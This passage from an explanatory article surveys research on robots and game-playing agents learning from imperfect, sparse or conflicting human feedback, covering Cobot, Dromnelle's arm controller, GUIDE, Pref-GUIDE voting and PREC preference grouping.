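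Both studies applied the same weight to everyone. Advise would instead weight each decoder by its accuracy. Each label from a decoder that is right 90% of the time would shift the odds by a factor of 9, compared with 1.5 for a decoder that is right 60% of the time. Neither study tested live teaching, because the recordings came from an earlier experiment in which people watched a different robot.

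### Mistaken, or after something else?

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with an imperfect teacher and no correct task reward cannot determine what people want. Suppose a teacher always praises the arm for putting the red cube in the blue box. The teacher may have misunderstood the task or may want the cubes sorted that way, and the labels would be the same in either case. ABLUF would treat the blue box as the teacher's preference, and consistent, quick responses would only make the praise look more trustworthy.

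In a simulated grid world, Scherf and colleagues tested a learner that always got the same wrong advice in one cell. The learner judged advice by its consistency and by whether it looked optimal in hindsight. Even with task reward, it learned more slowly than one that ignored advice. It did better once they added an artificial signal that the adviser was unsure. The confident colour sorters would not have given that signal.

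Task reward can show that a teacher is mistaken only if it includes everything people care about. Suppose a teacher objects whenever the arm swings a cube close to a glass, but the task reward counts only cubes in the right boxes. If such a swing was part of the arm's best round so far, REPaIR gives the objection a trust of 0 and turns it into praise. The people who sorted by colour were wrong only because the researchers had decided that weight mattered. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that when a teacher's estimated accuracy is low, someone should check the task reward as well as the teacher.

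A teacher who expects more as the robot improves can also look inaccurate. If a teacher praises a half-right drop five times, then objects to it five times once the arm has improved, the judgements cancel out. d is then 0, and Advise learns nothing from them, though all ten were sensible. A second teacher can reveal a mistake, but not if both teachers make it, and many of the 28 participants were misled by the same coloured labels.

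Designers can also test a teacher on cases with known answers before the lesson. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, did this with an AI model that judged whether a program had completed tasks on a computer. They measured how often the judge approved failures and rejected successes, then corrected its rewards for both error rates. This raised the success rate by an average of 5.1 percentage points over uncorrected rewards. A designer could test a person the same way, using a few recorded clips. This works for a task like sorting cubes by colour, where the designer knows the right answers, but not when the robot must learn the teacher's own preferences.

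## What can the robot do when the teacher rewards rarely or stops?

A robot needs many judgements to estimate how accurate its teacher is, and most people may not give that many. In *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) recorded how much feedback people gave when they were free to ignore the learner. Their learner, Cobot, was a chat program that spent most of its time in a busy public room of LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users to each other or staying silent. Anyone could reward or punish it with a command, and it also counted gestures such as a hug or a spanking as weaker signals.

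Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that, during an experiment from 10 May to 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every 20 actions. Of these users, 218 responded 20 times or fewer and only 15 responded 50 times or more. One person, User M, responded to 594 actions.

Cobot had a separate learner for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. This kept a very active teacher from controlling its behaviour for everyone, but it left most of the learners with little feedback to learn from. Twenty responses over nine actions average about two per action, and for most users the learned policy stayed close to random choice. User M liked "roll calls", a word game in which people declare that they share a feeling, and the policy learned for User M chose them 99% of the time. User S responded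 to only 69 actions but clearly preferred comments on the mood in the room. The policy for User S chose these 38% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. Users M and S also responded less and less often, even though Cobot was learning to do what they liked. Isbell and colleagues explain that satisfied people see no reason to keep rewarding correct behaviour. They also found that people in LambdaMOO valued novelty and tired of things they had once enjoyed. Bored and satisfied users both respond less, so the records can't show how much boredom and satisfaction each contributed to the decline. In Sophie's kitchen the number of rewards per action rose, but those teachers had a task to finish in a single session.

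Cobot learned only from people's responses. The cube arm also receives a task reward, so it can go on learning after its teacher has lost interest. Dromnelle and colleagues designed their method to allow this.

### A cheap learner and a costly planner

Their arm learns from the task reward in two ways at once. One is *model-free* and uses the same Q-learning rule as the first example of the cube arm. It chooses an action just by looking up stored values, which takes almost no computing. But even if the arm repeats the same moves every round, the first pick-up gains no value until the sixth success.

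The other way is *model-based*. A planner learns what each action leads to by counting:

T(s, a, s′) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

N(s, a) is the number of recent times the arm took action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) is how many of those times it ended up in state s′. The planner also remembers the latest reward, R, for each action. It then works out the action values by repeating this calculation across the states:

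Q(s, a) ← Σ T(s, a, s′) · [ R(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum covers every state s′ that the action might lead to. With the planner's γ of 0.95, a single success gives the first pick-up a value of about 0.77 (0.95⁵), provided the planner has already learned what the moves in between do. To ensure this, Dromnelle and colleagues let the arm move cubes around for 1,000 steps without reward before the lesson. But the planner has to redo its calculation for every decision.

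### Choosing between them

A controller decides in each state whether the model-free learner or the planner will choose the next action. It first measures how decided each of them is, using the *entropy* of its action probabilities:

H = −Σ P(a) · log₂ P(a)

Four equally likely actions give an entropy of 2, and a single certain action gives 0. The controller then combines entropy with the average time that each one has recently taken to decide:

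score = −(H + κ × computing time), where κ = exp(−9 × H of the model-free learner)

It picks the learner or the planner at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/0.02). The weight κ makes computing time matter only once the model-free learner is fairly sure what to do. Suppose that both have the same entropy and that the planner takes 0.05 seconds longer:

| Entropy of both | Weight of computing time, κ | Odds in favour of the model-free learner |
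|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 12 to 1 |

The planner and the model-free learner both learn from the result of every action, whichever one chose it, so the model-free learner also learns from the good routes the planner picks. In the simulations, the planner made most of the decisions just after the free exploration, and the model-free learner made most of them later.

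Entropy measures how settled a learner's choices are, but not whether they are correct. When all three cubes are on the table, for example, it doesn't matter which one the arm picks up first. A planner that has learned this has an entropy of about 1.6, so it scores worse than a model-free learner that has formed a habit of starting with the red cube.

### What one congratulation does

The simulated teacher can congratulate the arm on a correct drop. This adds a bonus of 0.1 the next time the arm is in the same situation:

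P(a) ∝ exp[ (Q(s, a) + 0.1 × G(s, a)) / 0.02 ]

G is 1 if the teacher congratulated the arm the last time it took that action in that state, and 0 otherwise. One congratulation therefore multiplies the odds of the action by exp(0.1/0.02), or about 148. If the arm is holding the red cube and its four options have equal value, one congratulation for choosing the red box raises the probability of that choice from 25% to 98%.

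The bonus affects only the arm's choice of action, not its stored action values. Dromnelle and colleagues chose this design because Knox and Stone had found that human reward helps more when it acts directly on a robot's choices than when it changes the values. With this design, the arm also can't learn to go in circles to collect praise, and generous and strict teachers have the same effect as long as they congratulate the same drops.

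The bonus for a praised drop disappears once the arm repeats the drop without new praise, so after the teacher stops, each bonus lasts for only one more use. By then the praise may have led the arm to the task reward several times, and the arm keeps the values it learned from those successes. Advise instead keeps every label it has received, so old praise still counts, including any that was mistaken.

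MIT EECS's *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* describes HuGE, which also avoids treating human feedback as the reward. It uses the feedback only to decide which areas the robot should explore. Its developers expected non-experts to make mistakes, and a robot that tries to maximise a reward learned from mistaken feedback can get stuck.

### How much help the arm needed

Dromnelle and colleagues compared the controller with three others: one that used only the model-free learner, one that used only the planner, and one that switched between the two at random. Each controller did 50 runs of 10,000 actions. The simulated teacher either congratulated the robot or took over and placed the cube itself, and failed to respond about 10% of the time. The robot still learned from what happened during a takeover.

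The table shows how many responses each arm needed before further help stopped improving its rate of reward.

| Arm | Congratulations | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free only | 300 | 200 |
| Planner only | 50 | 50 |
| Random switching | 20 | 50 |
| Controller | 30 | 50 |

Without a teacher, the model-free arm took a long time to start earning rewards steadily, but then earned them faster than the planner. The two mixed arms started early and also reached the highest rate. With congratulations, the mixed arms earned about as much as the model-free arm, which needed at least ten times as many congratulations. All four arms earned more in total with takeovers than with congratulations.

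An arm that already does well alone has little left to gain, so it soon reaches the point where more help makes no difference. The numbers therefore don't mean that the controller learned ten times as much from each congratulation. The arm with random switching needed even fewer congratulations than the controller and earned as much reward. The controller's benefit in this task was that it used hardly more computing than the model-free learner, while random switching used far more.

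Even 30 congratulations may be a lot to ask. Most of Cobot's users gave 20 responses or fewer in five months, and the children in the classroom study judged 15 answers per session.

In a harder version of the task, the arm had to put away the red cube first, then the green and then the blue, and any mistake meant starting again. A lamp with three lights showed how much of the sequence was correct, which raised the number of states from 112 to 147. After 10,000 actions, the model-free arm had earned about 40% less than in the first task, the planner 20% less and the two mixed arms 30% less. Dromnelle and colleagues then extended the runs to 20,000 actions. The controller again performed best while using very little computation, but it now needed several hundred responses, as did the planner and the other mixed arm. The model-free arm still needed about 300.

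### Does it work with any teacher?

In Dromnelle and colleagues' simulations, the teachers differed in how much they helped and in whether they congratulated the arm or took over. They never responded late, praised a wrong drop or punished, and their rewards couldn't vary in size because they either congratulated the arm or didn't. The simulations therefore support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that the controller performs well however variable the human feedback is.

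Dromnelle, Renaudo and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Computational Cost During Robot Navigation and Human–Robot Interaction*, used the same cube task to test false praise and forgetfulness. They varied the share of the teacher's responses that were mistaken or missing from 0 to 100%. The teacher was present for the first 500 of 10,000 steps.

When the teacher forgot to congratulate, the model-free arm's performance fell back towards the level it reached alone. The other three arms were hardly affected, since congratulations seemed to help only the model-free arm in these runs. Takeovers helped all four arms, and all four did worse when the teacher often failed to take over, though the model-free arm's performance dropped the most.

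False praise and wrong takeovers harmed every arm. The model-free arm was again harmed most, and the controller was harmed less. But at very high error rates, all four arms ended with less reward than they would have had without a teacher. The test was fairly mild, because the teacher was present for only 5% of the run. An arm that received no reward in that time and then recovered at once would lose no more than about 5% of its total.

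One reason for the harm may be that the bonus for praise was now 0.6 instead of 0.1. Suppose the arm is holding the last cube and has learned the task well. The right drop is worth 1. A wrong drop is worth 0.81, because the arm can correct it with two more moves (0.9²). With the old bonus, a wrong drop that the teacher has praised counts as 0.91, and the arm is still about 90 times as likely to choose the right box as the wrong one. With the new bonus, it counts as 1.41, and the arm is about 800 million times as likely to choose the wrong box. It will almost certainly keep repeating the mistake for as long as the teacher praises it.

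The reduction in computing time is clearer in the 2022 paper, where the controller used less than a quarter as much as random switching and about a tenth as much as the planner.

No real person has taught this arm. Dromnelle and colleagues planned to run the task with human participants and a Baxter robot, but dropped this during the lockdowns of 2020. The controller has run on a physical robot, but without a teacher. *How to reduce computation time while sparing performance during robot navigation?* (Dromnelle, Renaudo and colleagues, 2020), the navigation study that supplied most of the cube arm's settings, reports that a robot could adapt to changes by switching between the two ways of learning, and that it shifted to the one that needed less computation when the task was stable. The robot took about six hours to perform 1,600 actions. At that pace, the 10,000 actions of the cube task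 would take more than 37 hours.

### Confident about the wrong goal

Another simulation in the 2022 paper showed how confusing decisiveness with being right can do harm. The arm and a simulated person sat on opposite sides of a table and passed cubes to each other. At first they earned the reward when all the cubes were in the arm's container. After 5,000 steps, without warning, they had to put the cubes in the person's container instead.

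Before the goal changed, the controller earned as much reward as the planner with a third of the computation. Afterwards it fell behind the planner, and even the model-free arm caught up with it. When the old reward failed to appear, the planner dropped its old values at once, which left its options looking about equally good and raised its entropy. The model-free learner unlearned the old goal only gradually. The controller left the model-free learner in charge because its entropy was still lower. The arm therefore kept asking for cubes that the person was trying to put in the other container, which kept the pair from discovering the new goal.

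Dromnelle and colleagues solved this by comparing the planner's action values before and after each update. If the similarity between the two sets fell below 0.7, on a scale where 1 means their proportions are unchanged, they reset the model-free learner's values to zero. The controller then performed as well as the planner again. An ordinary discovery sometimes triggered the reset, but this did no visible harm. The researchers chose the threshold from simulations of the same two tasks they tested it on, so another task might need a different one.

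### When only the teacher can give reward

The fallback works only if the task reward matches what the teacher wants. According to the 2022 paper, the robot should learn whatever arrangement its user prefers, but in the simulations the arm earned its task reward only for matching colours. Its robustness to mistakes would therefore have made it ignore a teacher who wanted a different arrangement.

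Without any task reward, the method would retain almost nothing. Dromnelle and colleagues leave this case to future work, but under their formula all the action values would stay at 0, so only the bonus for praise would guide the arm. After the teacher left, the arm would probably repeat each praised drop once, lose the bonus and go back to choosing at random. A robot that has to learn a person's taste needs a lasting record of their feedback, such as TAMER's predictions, Cobot's separate policies or a reward model that can replace the teacher.

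The robot could also learn how each person teaches. This was the aim of a European project between ISIR, the Paris institute where Dromnelle and colleagues developed the controller, and the Athena Research Center in Greece. According to ISIR's *HumanE AI Net*, the robot would learn models of different feedback strategies, such as rewarding only correct actions or pointing out only wrong ones, and use these models to adjust its learning during the lesson. The researchers planned to work out the best possible solution mathematically and compare their method with it in simulations. AI4Europe's *Coping with the variability of human feedback during interactive learning* describes the same aim, and neither page gives results. The 2022 paper acknowledges funding from the same European network and has a co-author at Athena, but its controller does not model how the teacher gives feedback.

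## Do some people train better robots, and does pooling teachers help?

If reward styles differ this much, some people should end up with better robots than others. The GUIDE study is the most direct test of this. Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults who knew neither the games nor the learning method. They trained a game-playing program, the player, in three games:

- **Bowling:** The player chooses where to release the ball, when it starts to curve and in which direction. The task reward is the number of pins it knocks down.
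- **Find Treasure:** The player searches a maze and sees only the parts it has explored. Each step costs 1 point, the treasure is worth 10, and a round lasts at most 15 seconds.
- **Hide-and-seek:** The points and time limit are the same, but the player has to catch an opponent that runs away.

Teachers rated the player continuously with the mouse, from −1 to 1. At every step, GUIDE adds the rating to the task reward:

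reward = human rating + task reward

The player learns to maximise this sum over time, with γ = 0.99. In Knox and Stone's maze, a γ this high often led robots to go in circles for praise. The step penalty prevents that in GUIDE's two maze games. Even a top rating from the teacher at every step only cancels the penalty, so going in circles earns at most 0, while reaching the treasure earns 10.

During the lesson, GUIDE also trains a reward model to predict the teacher's rating from the situation and the player's action. It sets aside one in five recorded runs to test the model on runs it hasn't learned from. When the teacher leaves, the model's predictions replace the ratings, and the player keeps learning. Zhang and colleagues show examples of these predictions on new runs but don't report how accurate the predictions are overall.

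### What the teaching achieved

People gave feedback for up to 10 minutes per game, and the reward model then supplied it for another 10. Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with the same learner using task reward alone, and with a version of Deep TAMER they adapted to these games.

In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than with task reward alone and up to 50 points higher than Deep TAMER's. These figures seem to be for the 15 teachers who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests. For all 50 teachers, the paper reports a lead of up to 40 points over Deep TAMER and "a large margin" over task reward alone. These numbers are the largest gaps, and the paper shows the other results only as curves. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

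Part of the benefit probably came from better exploration. After two minutes of feedback from the 15 high scorers, players uncovered the maze faster than those without a teacher, but the difference disappeared later in training.

The comparison with task reward alone is more informative, because the main difference is the human feedback. Deep TAMER's teachers pressed buttons for "positive" and "negative", and the algorithm did not use the task reward and used only immediate feedback. Any of these differences from GUIDE could explain why it did worse.

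### Which abilities went with better players

Before teaching, each person took six short tests:

| Test | What the person had to do |
|---|---|
| Eye alignment | Line up a ball with a target across the screen |
| Reflex | Click as soon as the screen changes colour |
| Theory of behaviour | Predict where a moving ball will be one second later |
| Mental rotation | Find the one shape of three that doesn't match a target however it is turned |
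| Mental fitting | Find the one piece of three that fits a target |
| Spatial mapping | Watch a walk through a maze, then pick out its map |

People with higher overall test scores trained better players (p = 0.001), and mental rotation and mental fitting were the strongest indicators. The paper gives the Pearson correlation as 7.522, which is impossible because this coefficient must lie between −1 and 1. If the calculation included all 50 people, a p-value of 0.001 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.45, and test scores would account for about a fifth of the variation in results. A misplaced decimal point doesn't explain the error, since a correlation of 0.7522 would give a far smaller p-value.

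*CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024), which describes the software platform behind GUIDE, gives some support. In its study, 50 people took the same six tests and then trained the adapted Deep TAMER. Neither paper makes clear whether these were the same people as in the GUIDE study. People with higher overall test scores tended to train better players in all three games, but the link was significant only in Find Treasure (p < 0.01). In that game, people tended to do better if they had scored well on theory of behaviour, mental rotation or mental fitting. In hide-and-seek, people with quick reflexes tended to train better players, though the paper contradicts itself on whether this link was significant.

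Zhang and colleagues left out the spatial mapping test because nearly everyone did equally well on it. That left five ability scores and an overall score to compare with the scores from three games and their total, which makes 24 correlations. About one of these would look significant by chance, and they report seven or eight. But these overlap, because the total includes the Find Treasure score. They call the CREW results early explorations and draw no general conclusion from them.

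Neither study shows that good spatial reasoning makes someone a better teacher. A person who concentrates well or plays a lot of computer games might be good at both timed on-screen tests and rating a fast game. The studies didn't compare the high scorers' ratings with everyone else's, so high scorers may have reacted faster, rated more consistently or had a better idea of where the player should go. To separate these explanations, researchers could, for example, delay a quick teacher's ratings by half a second and see whether the player gets worse.

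Luck also affects the results. In the CREW study, each person had one training run per game. Two runs of the same learner can turn out very differently, so a poor result doesn't show that someone is a poor teacher.

### Fifty teachers vote

A household robot can't choose its teacher, but it could use what other people have taught on the same task. *Pref-GUIDE* tests this idea with the ratings from the GUIDE study. Its second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, combines the 50 reward models that Pref-GUIDE Individual trains, one for each teacher:

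1. It takes two short clips of a player's behaviour.
2. Each teacher's reward model predicts a reward for both clips, and the clip with the higher prediction gets that model's vote.
3. It averages the votes into a label between 0 and 1.
4. It trains a new reward model on these labels, and the player continues learning from that model.

Suppose 40 of the 50 models favour the first clip, so the label is 0.8. The new model fits this label best if the reward it predicts for the first clip is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, higher than for the second. If the vote is 26 to 24, the label is 0.52 and the best difference is only 0.08. A majority rule would give both pairs a label of 1, even though the second vote was nearly tied.

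Voting helps if people make different mistakes. If each model picks the better clip 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote among 15 models is right about 79% of the time, and among 50 about 90%. If most teachers share a misconception, like the people who sorted objects by colour instead of weight, voting makes the result worse.

Voting did better than both GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE Individual, whether the results covered all 50 teachers or only the 15 high scorers. In the two maze games, it also beat a reward that experts had designed, based on distance to the target and the area explored. The GUIDE paper had treated this reward as an upper limit on what human feedback could achieve.

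Voting draws on over eight hours of teaching in each maze game, compared with 10 minutes for a single teacher's model, so some of its advantage could come from having more data. To test this, the researchers trained one reward model on everyone's data. It did better than Voting in bowling but worse in both maze games, so more data alone doesn't explain Voting's results in those harder games. The researchers think the shared model did worse there because people gave conflicting labels to similar behaviour.

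Voting did about equally well with the 15 high scorers and with all 50 teachers, which suggests that it depends less on who is teaching. But this result is hard to interpret, because all 50 models vote in the description of the method, and it is unclear whether only 15 voted in the smaller test. If all 50 voted both times, the players learned from much the same rewards, so similar results would be unsurprising.

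The researchers also counted how much each group contributed to the winning side of the votes:

| Group by test score | Share of teachers | Bowling | Find Treasure | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 30% | 30.8% | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| Middle 20 | 40% | 39.2% | 40.4% | 40.1% |
| Bottom 15 | 30% | 30.0% | 29.8% | 29.0% |

The low scorers' models agreed with the majority almost as often as the high scorers' did, even in Find Treasure, where test scores were most clearly linked to results in the CREW study. The high scorers may therefore have judged good play much as everyone else did. Their advantage could have come from guiding the player better during the lesson, or from avoiding mistakes on a few important choices.

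### Unreliable in different ways

The teachers in these games all had the same goal, such as finding the treasure as quickly as possible, so when two of them disagreed about a clip, at least one was probably wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues study the same kind of disagreement with 100 simulated teachers. These teachers all compare pairs of recorded clips based on the same true reward, but they differ in how randomly they choose, how much they favour the end of a clip, how often they make a mistake (up to 20% of the time) and how readily they call two clips equal.

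Their method trains one reward model for everyone but restricts how strongly it can react to individual labels. The model first turns each situation and action into a bell curve of possible internal codes, and then turns a code into a reward. Training minimises two penalties:

total penalty = φ × (distance from a standard bell curve) + (error in predicting the teachers' choices)

With a large φ, the model can move away from the standard curve only where this greatly improves its predictions. This keeps the predicted rewards in a narrow range and makes them less likely to swing as contradictory labels arrive. The method also trains several of these models and gives more weight to those whose curves are further from the standard one, assuming that they have learned more about the case at hand. If two models are at distances of 2 and 1, their weights are 73% and 27%.

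On a simulated walking task, a standard method scored about 1,000 with a perfect teacher and about half that with the 100 imperfect ones. The new method almost reached the perfect-teacher score. On a running task, raising φ from 1 to 10 and then to 100 raised the score from about 200 to 400 and then to nearly 600. The new method's advantage was clear with 10 teachers and larger with 100, but with only one teacher, both methods fell short of the perfect-teacher score. The new method is therefore useful when a robot has many teachers, but does little for a robot with one unreliable owner.

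### Wanting different things

A consensus can be harmful when people want different results. Suppose 30 of 50 people want the cube arm to move fast, and 20 want it to move slowly because there are glasses on the table. Voting gives fast movement a label of 0.6, and the arm moves fast for everyone. A label of 0.5 is also unclear, because it could mean that nobody has a preference or that half the group wants fast movement and half wants slow.

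Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a compromise between one policy for everyone and one for each person. Their method, PREC, sorts people into a few groups and trains one policy per group. A small number of policies is also easier to check for safety, which matters for devices such as powered exoskeletons that have to meet medical regulations. People label recorded clips as good or bad, and PREC works as follows:

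1. It trains a network on everyone's clips, without the labels, to predict how the robot's state will change after each action. This gives all the groups a shared description of the robot's behaviour.
2. For each group, it trains a reward model that uses this description.
3. It calculates how probable each person's labels are under each group's model, and moves the person to the group that explains them best.
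4. It retrains each group's model. Members' labels count fully, and everyone else's count for 5%.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, then trains a policy for each group.

The probability in step 3 is a product over all of a person's labels. If one group's model gives each label a probability of 0.8 and another's gives 0.6, the odds favour the first group by about 4 to 1 after five labels and by more than a million to 1 after 50. A few labels can therefore be enough to place someone in a group, even if they are far too few to train a separate reward model. The 5% in step 4 keeps small groups stable. If a group has two members out of 30 people, the other 28 together count as much as 1.4 members.

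### How well grouping worked

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 artificial users. Each user cared to different degrees about three qualities, such as saving energy, keeping a stable posture and walking with a regular gait. With 50 labels per user, the researchers used the silhouette score to measure how well the groups matched the users' true preferences. The best possible score is 1, and random groups score around 0 or below.

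| Number of groups | PREC | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The best alternatives were given the three qualities the users cared about, while PREC had only the robot's movements. The difference is small for two groups and large for five.

The researchers then scored how well each policy suited its user, from 0 to 1. When the labels had no errors, PREC with three or five groups had the highest average score on all four robots, and also the highest average among the least satisfied 30%. The pattern was largely the same when they altered 16% or 28% of the labels. They also adapted Xue and colleagues' method to this test. It tended to do better than simple pooling but worse than PREC, as expected when users disagree about the goal as well as how to judge it.

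Grouping still left some people badly served. On a four-legged robot, PREC's average score was 0.47, but the least satisfied 30% averaged only 0.17.

The best approach also depended on how much feedback each person gave. When each user gave 10 to 50 labels on a one-legged hopping robot, PREC did much better overall than a single shared policy or individual policies. The shared policy was competitive only for the least satisfied users. When each user gave 500 labels, individual policies had the highest average score. Most of Cobot's users gave 20 responses or fewer, which is in the range where grouping helped most.

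Each of GUIDE's teachers gave about 1,200 ratings in a ten-minute lesson, yet their individual reward models did worse than the combined vote. This is consistent with the hopping result, because ratings half a second apart are often of nearly the same behaviour and so contain much less information than 1,200 separate labels. The teachers also shared a goal, so they lost nothing by combining their judgements.

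PREC has been tested only with artificial users, who all called a clip good if it scored above 0.5 by their own criteria, so none was stricter than the others. If the generous and strict teachers of the cube arm labelled clips, the generous one might call every drop good and the strict one every drop bad. PREC could then put them in different groups, although they want the same thing. Pref-GUIDE's comparisons would remove this difference. A robot could therefore compare each person's own ratings first and then group people by the results, but neither paper tests this.
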